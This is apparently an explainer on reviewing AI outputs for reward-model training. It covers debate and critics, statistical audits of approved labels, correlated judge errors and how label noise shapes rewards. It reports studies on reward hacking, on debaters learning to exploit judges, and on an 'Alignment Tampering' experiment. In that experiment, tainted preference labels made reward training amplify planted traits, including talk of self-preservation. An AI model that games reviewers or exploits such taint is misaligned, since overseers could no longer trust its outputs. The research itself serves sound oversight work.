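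The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers the researchers could check automatically. Judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who accepts every answer scores badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
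| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

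Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate made no difference. With gpt-oss, for example, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because both conditions failed in both pairings, the experiment can't show whether meeting one would be enough. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

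Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening arguments reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, a single independent critique may therefore do nearly as well as a debate and cost less. Adding a second model to argue for an answer didn't have the same effect on the programming problems.

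The evidence on human judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from one side made no significant difference. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Still, 57.6% isn't much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to some of them raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

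In Jain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw arguments on both sides were right 64.9% of the time on the difficult sentences, slightly less often than reviewers with no help, though the difference wasn't significant. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they may have ignored it. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the model hadn't learned to argue both sides. The study also used a single exchange, whereas each debater in Carro and colleagues' study had three turns.

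Elasky and colleagues tested only the labels, and better labels don't guarantee a better model after training. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score highly without doing the task properly. They cite another in which training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### Which help would expose the pump assumption?

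A critic, fact-checker or debater could easily confirm that 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but help that catches only visible errors can make matters worse. In the earlier comparison, the tidy pump answer beat an answer with a visible conversion error 85% of the time. If a critic helped reviewers catch every visible error but no more hidden assumptions than before, the tidy answer would win 90% of the time. It keeps its advantage until the help makes the assumption at least as easy to notice as the visible error.

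A critic could expose the assumption by comparing the answer with the prompt, but it may need explicit instructions to do so. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), most models relied on such instructions to find flawed premises in users' questions. Model judges can also miss gaps in an answer's reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) removed steps from chains of reasoning, and three leading models still overrated the reasoning's completeness.

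In Kong and colleagues' test of proof checking, GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 112 flawed proofs, only one of which had what they classed as an assumption error. This is encouraging only if many of the test's flawed proofs contained such errors, and we don't know how many did. The pump error might also fit their category of reasoning errors, which includes unjustified leaps and accounted for 74 of the 112.

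It would be better to instruct the critic to fill in the review form's assumption list and quote the part of the prompt relevant to each entry. OpenAI's bug-planting method could also be adapted to train critics for this task. Contractors would insert an unsupported assumption into a sound answer and leave the later steps unchanged, and the critic would be rewarded for finding it.

For some problems, a formal logic solver can do this check. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each step of an argument into formal logic, then used a solver to test whether the step followed from the premises it cited. This method agreed with experts on 95% of proofs, compared with 84% for the best model judge, even though the judge had a reference answer. The solver would reject the pump multiplication if independence were missing from the stated premises. But the model doing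 the translation might add independence when the argument never stated it, and ordinary questions are harder to translate than the logic puzzles in this test.

Evidence would help a reviewer who hadn't seen the sentence about the shared power supply, for instance because it was on page 40 of a manual. But the tool that finds the evidence would have to search the manual for anything the pumps share. A fact-checker that splits the answer into claims might confirm the failure rate and the multiplication but never check whether the pumps fail independently, because the answer doesn't mention it.

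In a debate, the critic's opening statement would be enough if it pointed out the shared supply, which a reviewer could check against the prompt in a minute. But a critic copied from the model that wrote the answer may make the same assumption and agree, leaving the reviewer more confident in the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could bring out hidden assumptions in less structured work, such as scientific proposals, but they haven't tested this.

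The best choice among critics, evidence and debate depends on why reviewers miss the flaw. If they lack a fact, a developer can show them relevant quotes without a verdict. If they have the facts but don't see how they fit together, a single critique is a better first choice, provided the critic does better than the reviewers on examples with known answers. A longer debate is worth using only if it improves reviewers' judgments enough to justify the extra reading.

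An expert who already knows which assumptions matter can give the model a narrower task. Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who check an AI's proposed decision tend to anchor on it. Dietz instead has experts decide what information matters, and the AI only looks for that information in the answers. For the pump question, an expert could require answers to account for the shared supply.

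Reviewers should record their own verdict before seeing any help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on the help. A developer should also test the help on flawed answers that the AI wrongly approves, and compare reviewers' false positive rate on those answers with and without it. The developer should repeat the test as reviewers gain experience, because help that was useful in their first week may later make them less accurate.

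## Auditing approved labels before training on them

Even with good forms and help, reviewers will approve some flawed answers. Before training a reward model on their labels, a developer can check a sample of the approved answers and estimate how many are flawed. At this stage, the developer can fix wrong labels without retraining a model.

### The audit, step by step

1. Write down what counts as a flaw.
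2. Set a limit, the largest flawed share the developer is willing to train on.
3. Draw a random sample of the outputs that reviewers approved.
4. Have a stronger panel judge each output without knowing the reviewers' verdict.
5. Estimate the flawed share, with a margin of error, and compare it with the limit.

A developer has to set the highest acceptable error rate before seeing the audit's results, because one who has already paid for the labels will be tempted to accept whatever rate the audit finds.

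The definition of a flaw should cover answers that are right for the wrong reasons. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts grade whole proofs because a solution with flawed reasoning can still end in the correct answer. Their guideline gives 6 points out of 7 to a proof with minor errors and 1 point to a mostly incorrect proof, so the line between recoverable and fatal errors could fall anywhere in a wide range. For the pump question, the definition should count an unsupported assumption as a flaw whenever the conclusion depends on it. Otherwise some panel members will mark the tidy answer as flawed and others will accept it as a simplification.

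A panel is stronger than the reviewers if it has something they lacked, such as more expertise, more time, the full source material or a reference solution. The developer should mix some rejected outputs into the sample, because if it contained only approved ones, the panel would know the reviewers' verdict on all of them.

Preference labels complicate the audit because a reviewer who picks the better of two answers hasn't necessarily judged it sound. The panel should judge both answers in each pair. The developer can then separately count the pairs in which reviewers preferred a flawed answer to a sound one and the pairs in which both answers were flawed.

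### The reviewers' error rate and the data's error rate

The false positive rate describes the reviewers, while the flawed share describes the data they produce. Suppose 30% of outputs are flawed, and reviewers accept 40% of the flawed ones and 90% of the sound ones. Then

$$\text{flawed share} = \frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.12}{0.75} = 16\%$$

The reviewers approve 40% of flawed outputs (the false positive rate), but only 16% of the outputs they approve are flawed. If the same reviewers worked on easier questions, where 10% of outputs were flawed, about 5% of approved outputs would be flawed. On harder questions, where 60% of outputs were flawed, it would be 40%. A developer therefore can't audit one set of prompts and assume the result holds for another.

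*Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives the same relationship for a system that holds back some of a model's answers for review and releases the rest. With $\pi_0$ as the share of flawed answers at the start, $R$ as the share of those that the system holds back, and $b$ as the share of all answers it holds back, the flawed share of what remains is

$$\pi_0 \, \frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

In the example, $\pi_0$ is 0.30, $R$ is 0.60 and $b$ is 0.25, which again gives a flawed share of 16%. If reviewers caught another 10% of the flawed outputs without rejecting more outputs overall, that share would fall by 4 percentage points. On the easier questions, the same improvement would lower it by only 1.2 points.

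An audit of approved outputs estimates what share of them are flawed, but it can't give the false positive rate, which also depends on how many flawed outputs the reviewers rejected. This is another reason to include rejected outputs in the sample.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose the panel examines 400 approved outputs and finds flaws in 32 of them, or 8%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

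$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{400}} = 0.08 \pm 0.027$$

so the flawed share is probably between 5.3% and 10.7%. If the limit was 5%, the data fails. If the limit was 10%, the estimate is below it but the interval isn't, and a cautious developer would check more outputs before training. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many outputs. The size of the full dataset hardly matters: a sample of 400 is about as informative for 40,000 labels as for 4 million.

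The margin-of-error formula fails when the panel finds no flaws, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, the developer can calculate the share of flawed labels that would leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. For 300 outputs, solving $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 1\%$. A clean sample of 300 is therefore consistent with about 10,000 flawed labels in a million.

These calculations treat the sampled outputs as independent. Answers to the same prompt often share a mistake, so it's safer to sample prompts and take one answer from each.

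### Planting flaws to test the panel

The panel will miss some flaws too. If it finds only 80% of them, the 8% it reported corresponds to a true share of 8% / 0.8 = 10%. When the panel also condemns some sound outputs, the correction becomes

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{q - w}{d - w}$$

where $q$ is the share of outputs that the panel marks as flawed, $d$ is the share of real flaws it finds, and $w$ is the share of sound outputs it wrongly marks. With $w$ at 2%, the corrected share in the example is 7.7%.

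To measure $d$, the developer can plant known flaws in otherwise sound outputs, mix those outputs into the panel's work and count how many of the flaws the panel finds. Software testers did the same with bugs in the 1970s. If the panel finds 40 of 50 planted flaws, the estimate of $d$ is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. That uncertainty alone gives a range of 9% to 12% for the corrected share. The developer must remove the planted flaws before training.

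A correction based on a small test is unreliable. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator checking the labels of image benchmarks missed 29% of the 14 known wrong labels on which the annotator reached a decision, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 12% to 55%. The correction is also unreliable when a judge flags flawed and sound items at nearly the same rate. The same study tried it with model judges that had caught 1 of the 14 wrong labels in another sample, and the resulting estimate of 43% had an interval from 16% to 70%.

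We can't soundly correct the accuracy estimate without testing the panel of human checkers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that one verdict per output generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy when the checkers' reliability is unknown.

The planted flaws also need to resemble the real ones, since detection rates vary widely by type. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 known errors in manuscripts. The better one found 67% of invalid statistical claims when it read only the text, but neither found any case of a manuscript reversing the direction of a trend. Detection rates vary as widely between reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 61% to 81% of the errors planted in scientific papers, depending on the system and the field, while two open-weight systems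 found less than 3%.

An average detection rate can therefore hide the flaws that matter most here. Suppose the panel finds 38 of 40 planted arithmetic slips but only 4 of 10 planted assumptions, for an average of 84%. Among the 32 real flaws it found, 12 were slips and 20 were assumptions. Correcting with the average gives a flawed share of 9.5%. Correcting each type separately gives

$$\frac{12/0.95 + 20/0.40}{400} \approx 15.7\%$$

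### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Planting flaws only tests for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Another method uses the overlap between two people who check the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 30 flaws and the other finds 25, with 15 in common. The first checker found 15 of the second's 25, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 30 flaws are 60% of the total, there are 50:

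$$\frac{30 \times 25}{15} = 50$$

Together they found 40 different flaws, so about 10 remain. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for proofreaders in 1975. Klazar (2025) proves in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that it is usually close to the true total when there are many errors and the proofreaders notice them independently. Without independence, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the outputs also contain 30 unsupported assumptions that neither checker would notice. The counts would still be 30, 25 and 15, and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 80.

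The estimate can be too low even when the checkers don't influence each other and every flaw can be found. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard. Each checker finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 50 in all. About 41 of these are the same flaws, nearly all of them easy, so the estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. It is too low because the large overlap on easy flaws makes both checkers seem more thorough than they are.

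Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the underestimate is substantial. A developer auditing labels should therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

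Pairing different kinds of checker may help. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. But if the two checkers specialise in different flaws, they will find few of the same ones, and an estimate of the total number of flaws based on that overlap will be too high.

### Why agreement isn't evidence of correctness

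Developers often ask several reviewers to judge the same output and trust their judgment if they agree. If the reviewers in the earlier example make independent mistakes, requiring two approvals would reduce the flawed share from 16% to about 8%, and requiring three would reduce it to under 4%. If all the reviewers accept and reject the same outputs, however, the flawed share stays at 16% even though they agree 100% of the time.

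Model judges are often closer to this second case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two answers in over 1,000 pairs with known labels, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. For $n$ judges with average correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

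which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. The figure describes how precisely the judges' average error rate can be estimated, not how accurate their majority vote is.

More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was only slightly more accurate, at 93.3%. Adding weaker judges to a panel of six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the first three models.

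In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The judges may have learned the same mistakes from the same data, but *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that errors would also cluster if some items were harder than others. The cause makes little difference to an audit, because the panel approves the flawed output either way.

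One remedy is to test the panel on a small set of outputs with trusted labels and look for flaws that most members miss. Where possible, the labels should come from a source other than the panel's own judgement. For the pumps, a long record of how often both failed together would expose the wrong estimate, even if nobody on the panel had considered whether the failures were independent.

### Proofs that passed eight checks

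Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, measured how reliable agreement between automatic checks is. They had models solve 300 textbook problems, most of them proofs. GPT-5.6 Luna then reviewed each solution eight times using a reference solution, and a solution passed only if no review found a substantive error.

To test this system, the researchers drew 600 solutions, 150 from each of four groups defined by how many reviews had found no error. A simple random sample would have included fewer than 50 solutions in which seven reviews had found no error, too few to learn much about them. Mathematicians with doctorates or comparable qualifications judged the solutions without seeing the automatic verdicts.

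| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Solutions in which people found a substantive error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 76.4% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 96.4% |

Therefore, 7.5% of the solutions that passed were flawed, with an interval from 4.1% to 12.3%. Weighting the groups by size shows that about half of all solutions had substantive errors and that the system passed about 6% of those. If the eight reviews had erred independently, only 0.4% of flawed solutions would have passed all eight, even with a reviewer that missed half of all errors.

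The strict rule still helped, because also accepting solutions with seven clean reviews would have raised the flawed share to 11%. But the mathematicians found 68% of those solutions acceptable, so the rule also discarded good work.

A second mathematician judged 180 of the solutions and agreed with the first on 89.4% of them. When both rejected a solution, they placed the first error at the same step only 53% of the time. Reviewers can agree that a solution is flawed without agreeing on what is wrong with it, so the panel should give reasons as well as verdicts.

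### Checking the labels that look suspicious

Developers can also use software to pick out suspicious labels. This finds more errors per hour of checking, but the error rate among those labels is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. For example, 24% of the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged turned out to have serious problems, but the rate among those it didn't flag could be very different.

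Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 human comparisons for training. For each comparison, they found others with similar prompts and measured how showing a model one of those as an example changed its prediction of the recorded label. They flagged the comparisons with the most extreme changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the labels wrong in 32.4% of the flagged comparisons and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones.

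The 14.9% figure is the better guide to the whole dataset, but it depends heavily on the model used as judge. Song and colleagues didn't collect new human labels, and Gemini saw each comparison beside the similar one that contradicted it most. Gemini identified 191 errors in the dataset's test set. At least one of two other models agreed on 118 of them, and both agreed on only 38.

Some answers that received the highest helpfulness rating in the HelpSteer2 dataset contained invented citations and wrong dates. Song and colleagues suggest that raters may favour fluent, well-formatted answers even when those answers contain false information.

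A search for contradictions will miss mistakes that reviewers make consistently. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents. Common error-detection tools train a model on the labels and then flag those to which the model assigns a low probability. Many of the labels in this dataset were wrong in the same way, so the model learned the mistake and assigned the wrong labels a high probability. Similarly, if reviewers always approve answers that multiply probabilities without checking for independence, none of those approvals will look unusual. An audit therefore needs to check a random sample of labels, even when the developer has a good detector.

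### Labels with a recorded derivation

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labelling system that records how each label was produced, so that an auditor who finds a wrong label can see how it came about. A language model answers fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred.

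Lyu and Rahmani could recompute all 465 of their training labels from the stored answers without running the language model again. But if the model misread the prompt, applying the rules to its stored answers again will produce the same wrong label.

The model misread some prompts. Lyu and Rahmani compared its answers with the most common answer from six people, and it was right about whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions in 139 of 182 cases. In the other 43, the model reported a request for steps that most people didn't see. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can lead the rules to classify a useful answer as harmful and rank a refusal above it. Nobody checked the model's answers about the responses.

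A derivation for the tidy pump answer might record that the failures are independent, that multiplication is therefore valid, and that the answer is sound. Recomputing the label from these entries would give "sound" again, but an auditor can compare the independence entry with the prompt and see where the label went wrong. Lyu and Rahmani didn't test whether such records help people find more errors.

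### Could working conditions bias a whole team?

Working conditions might also give reviewers a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that people who label data under prolonged stress, or who see a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation, and the paper has no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels for any model.

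Their calculation shows why such a bias would matter if it exists. Suppose 20% of labels come from reviewers under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. Across all labels, the preference for that answer would then rise by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this bias, as with any bias that reviewers share.

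Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. With 1,000 reviewers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the results would be about as precise as those from 48 independent reviewers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 for illustration and say nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF reviewers.

Checking the reward model against more labels from the same team, or from an audit panel working under the same conditions, wouldn't reveal the bias, because those labels would contain it too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for unconditional support grows as reviewers spend longer with distressing material. Only companies with records of individual reviewers can check this prediction. A controlled experiment could separate strain from other causes by randomly assigning reviewers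 to neutral or stressful conditions and giving both groups the same pairs.

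## Fitting the reward model and testing what it learned

After the audit, the developer fits the reward model to labels that still contain some mistakes. Many of these mistakes do little harm because they only narrow the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, but the harmful ones make the reward model score the bad answer higher.

### Which mistakes average out

Suppose reviewers prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time but misclick in one comparison out of ten. The better answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. The best-fitting score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, so the reward model still scores the better answer higher, but by less. Misclicks would reverse the order only if they happened more than half the time.

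Reward models tolerate a lot of this kind of noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs on which guessing gets 50%. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the training labels randomised, 76% with half randomised, and 53% with all of them randomised. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the choice a noise-free reviewer would have made. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was looser, perhaps because it takes more data to average out the noise.

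Neither kind of noise makes reviewers favour the worse answer overall. Real labelling mistakes are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns in the labels. If reviewers guessed on pairs too hard for them, the two answers would only tie. Reviewers favour the flawed answer only if they miss the flaw and also like something else about the answer.

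### How often reviewers have to notice

A simple model shows how these two things combine. A reviewer compares a flawed answer with a sound one. With probability $d$ the reviewer notices the flaw and picks the sound answer. Otherwise the reviewer goes by everything else, such as clarity and length, and picks the flawed answer with probability $s$. The flawed answer therefore wins with probability

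$$P = (1-d)\,s$$

and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward advantage of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. The table assumes that the flawed answer is the more attractive one to a reviewer who has missed the flaw, with $s = 0.8$.

| Reviewers who notice the flaw ($d$) | Flawed answer wins | Learned reward advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 30% | 56% | +0.24 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
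| 80% | 16% | −1.66 |

Setting $P$ to one half gives the break-even point:

$$d = 1 - \frac{1}{2s}$$

At $s = 0.8$ this is 37.5%. It can't exceed 50%, so if more than half of reviewers notice a flaw, the flawed answer won't get a higher reward, however polished it is. If the flawed answer has no special appeal ($s = 0.5$), reviewers never prefer it on average, even when almost all of them miss the flaw.

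This is why a missed assumption can be worse than a missed typo. The tidy pump answer is short and definite because it leaves out the shared supply, so the omission that makes it wrong also raises $s$. A critic or a better form doesn't have to make reviewers perfect, since under the formula, raising $d$ from 30% to 40% would be enough to turn the reward against the flawed answer in this example.

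The model leaves out reviewers who notice a flaw but still pick the flawed answer. If they make up a tenth of those who notice, the break-even point rises from 37.5% to about 43%. Other reviewers may see a flaw in the sound answer that isn't there, which also helps the flawed one. The model treats noticing a flaw as unrelated to the answer's appeal, although a confident answer may well discourage people from checking it. It also assumes that the reward model fits the win rate exactly. The values of $d$ and $s$ are invented, but a trial with planted flaws could estimate both if reviewers explained their choices.

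When $d$ is below the break-even point, majority voting favors the flawed answer more often than a single reviewer does. At a $d$ of 30%, a majority of three independent reviewers prefers the flawed answer 59% of the time, compared with 56% for one reviewer. If the developer trains on the majority verdict alone, the flawed answer's reward advantage grows from 0.24 to 0.36. At a $d$ of 50%, majority voting reduces how often the flawed answer wins from 40% to 35%.

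Averages over many kinds of flaw can also mislead. Suppose nine in ten flawed answers have a subtle flaw and win 56% of their comparisons with sound answers, while the tenth has a blatant flaw and wins 5%. Flawed answers then win 50.9% of comparisons overall. But a reward model that can tell the two kinds apart will learn a reward advantage of 0.24 for the subtle flaws and a penalty of 2.94 for the blatant ones, which averages out to a penalty of 0.08. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for answers that agree with a mistaken user, showing that rare, heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. The average reward difference determines whether flawed answers as a group start to become more common under weak optimization, but even when it is negative, answers with subtle flaws can still receive more reward than sound ones, as they do here.

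### A trait that came along with quality

Reviewers can also teach a reward model to favour something unwanted even when they judge every pair correctly. In the clearest demonstration, the *Alignment Tampering* experiment described earlier, Hahm and colleagues trained a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI".

The good answers were accurate and safe, while the bad ones told the user to do something harmful and gave no warning. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked each set of four, and the best and worst became a training pair.

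To check that people would choose similarly, the researchers paid 20 crowdworkers to each pick the best and worst answers for 50 prompts, which gave 993 usable pairs.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | GPT-4.1's labels | Crowdworkers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "AI" | Doesn't | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Doesn't | Contains "AI" | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Contains "AI" | Contains "AI" | 3.12% | 4.23% |
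| Doesn't | Doesn't | 55.55% | 58.41% |

More than half of the training pairs give no evidence about whether the word "AI" makes an answer preferable. In nearly all the rest, the preferred answer is the one with the word, so the reward model learned to favor it. In a test on 1,000 closely matched pairs, the model preferred the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time. Answers with the word scored 5.84 on average, compared with 5.23 for those without it.

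Training against this reward then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%, both with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and with DPO. Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, raised the share from 20% to 60% at N = 16. Best-of-N also amplified nine other planted traits, including brand promotion, sexist propaganda and talk of self-preservation.

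The follow-up experiments make the explanation convincing. Best-of-16 tripled the frequency of "AI", from 11% to 33%, even when answers containing the word were only slightly better than the others, but it didn't raise the frequency when the two kinds were about equally good. The phrase "can you", which triggered the behaviour in the main experiment, was unnecessary. The effect also didn't require a policy that already linked the word to quality. Two fresh models used the word more often after PPO training on rewards learned from the tainted labels (from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other). When tainted pairs were mixed with ordinary human comparisons, a 5% share was enough for best-of-N to amplify the word.

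The preferred answers in this experiment really were better, so the labels weren't mistaken. The experiment therefore shows that a flaw can earn reward because it tends to appear in good answers, even if nobody finds it attractive, which is slightly different from what the break-even calculation shows. The same might happen with flawed reasoning if a model explains things clearly but habitually assumes independence.

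But a keyword is about the easiest trait a reward model could learn. An unstated assumption has no fixed wording, so a reward model might instead learn to reward a related trait, such as short calculations. The gap in quality between the helpful answers and the dangerous instructions was also extreme. Hahm and colleagues didn't test an unsupported assumption in place of the keyword.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

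A reward model that outputs only a number doesn't show what it has learned. Newer ones, called generative reward models, write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. A developer can check whether the critique mentions the premise.

The usual training still rewards only the verdict, though, and with two options a random verdict is right half the time. A model that can judge 60% of pairs correctly and picks at random on the rest will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be due to chance.

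*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using HelpSteer3, the collection of expert comparisons whose reviewers had to explain each preference. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. On maths problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, correct results with bad reasoning were very rare. All these models are now old, so current rates may be lower.

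A critique counts as flawed here if it shares too few of its main points with the reviewer's. The researchers tested this comparison on 49 critiques that they labelled by hand. It gave the right result 92% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the points, compared with 73% when the same model judged the critiques directly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the HelpSteer3 explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them each of 19 models found. The best models found about 40%. In one example, the task was to write advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the expert preferred. o3 found three of the expert's four reasons, including the missing product name and the broken limit, but o3-mini found none. It praised the winning answer for its label, "Under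 100 Characters", without checking the length.

When a model was trained on verdicts alone, the share of human reasons it found fell from 25% to 21%, while its verdicts during training were about as accurate as those of a model that was also rewarded for its reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. General praise earned the same reward as checking the evidence, which takes more effort.

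### Training on human critiques

Both teams responded by rewarding the critique as well as the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored how well the critique matched the human reasons, and set that score to 0 if the verdict was wrong. The share of human reasons that the model found rose to 37%, and its accuracy on JudgeBench, a difficult test of judging ability, was 82%, compared with 76% for training on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the model began to give verdicts that didn't follow from its own critique.

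Wang, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a good critique whenever the verdict was right. Few datasets contain human critiques, so they trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without a human critique, and kept updating that model as the critiques changed. Accuracy rose on all seven of their benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

Training the reward model on critiques also seems to improve the policy. Four model judges preferred a policy trained with this reward model 52% of the time and one trained with the verdict-only version 39% of the time, with the rest ties. When each reward model chose the best of eight programs, the critique-trained version's choices passed the tests 86% of the time, while the verdict-only version's passed 75% of the time, slightly below the 77% for a single attempt. Both teams work at Alibaba and drew their human critiques mainly from the same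 dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated studies would be.

Human critiques can correct a reward model that ignores what reviewers noticed. They can't supply what reviewers missed, and may even punish a model for finding it. Say the reviewer preferred the tidy pump answer for two reasons, that it is clear and that the multiplication is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues' score, called average precision, gives more credit for human reasons near the top of the model's list. A critique that lists those two reasons scores 1. One that first objects to the independence assumption and then lists the same two scores

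$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.58$$

and it earns even that only if it goes on to choose the tidy answer. If it chooses the sound one, the reward is zero.

DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing system from November 2025 whose grader has its own checker, handles critiques differently. Shao and colleagues had experts score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader's reward is

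$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $s'$ is the grader's score and $s$ is the expert's. $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's rating of whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The flaws don't have to appear on a human list, so a grader can earn full reward for describing a real error in its own way.

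The expert's score still limits the grader. If an expert passes a proof that rests on a false assumption, a grader that finds the assumption and gives the proof 0 gets no reward, however good its explanation. The second model checks whether the flaws the grader reports are real, so it isn't designed to find flaws the grader missed. The automatic labelling that Shao and colleagues used in their last two rounds reduces this limit, because repeated checks can confirm a flaw that no expert has marked.

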